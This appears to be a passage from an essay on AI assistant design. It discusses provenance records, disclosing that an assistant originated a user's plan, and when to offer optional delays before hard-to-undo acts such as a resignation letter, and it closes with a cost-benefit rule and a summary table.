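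A provenance record can be much narrower. It only needs to log what the assistant suggested and when, not Maya's moods or fears. She could keep it on her own device and delete it once she has decided. Even one line about freelancing would show that she was thinking of leaving, so she should also be able to turn the record off. If she did, the assistant would have to admit that it can't tell her where the plan came from.

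The remaining objection is that questioning Maya is paternalistic, because she is a competent adult who has asked for something within her rights. That is a good reason to send the letter and let her waive any delay, but a weak reason not to tell her where the plan came from. An estate agent who recommends a flat they own should say so, and few buyers would feel insulted. The notice is likewise about the assistant's conduct, and Maya may do as she likes with it.

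Optional delays are harder to defend, because many people accept whatever a system proposes. If an assistant offers to hold the letter until Monday, some people will wait when they would have done better to send it. An assistant that offered delays only to users it considered unstable or dependent would also be judging them, often on little evidence. It is fairer to base the offer on the act and on the assistant's part in suggesting it, so that everyone in Maya's position gets the same offer. Users could also choose in advance which kinds of act should trigger the offer.

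### Matching the measure to the stakes

A version of the rule for disclosing an idea's origin can guide when the assistant offers a delay. It should offer one only if the chance that waiting would change the decision, multiplied by the harm this would avoid, is greater than the harm from waiting. Suppose, in the same invented units as before, that the harm from a mistaken resignation is 5,000 and the harm from waiting until Monday is 50. The offer is then worthwhile if waiting would change more than one decision in a hundred. If waiting would lose Maya a contract worth 5,000 units, the offer is not worthwhile even if waiting is certain to change her decision.

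| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a recipe it suggested | Give the recipe |
| The user raises a problem that could lead to a major decision | Ask for the user's own view before suggesting options, and record what it suggests |
| It is about to store or act on a preference it prompted | Label the preference as prompted and give it less weight |
| The user tells it to do something that is hard to undo and that it first suggested | Show the origin and the missing options, and offer a delay and a restatement |
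| The same, but waiting would be costly | Show the origin and the missing options, then act if the user confirms |
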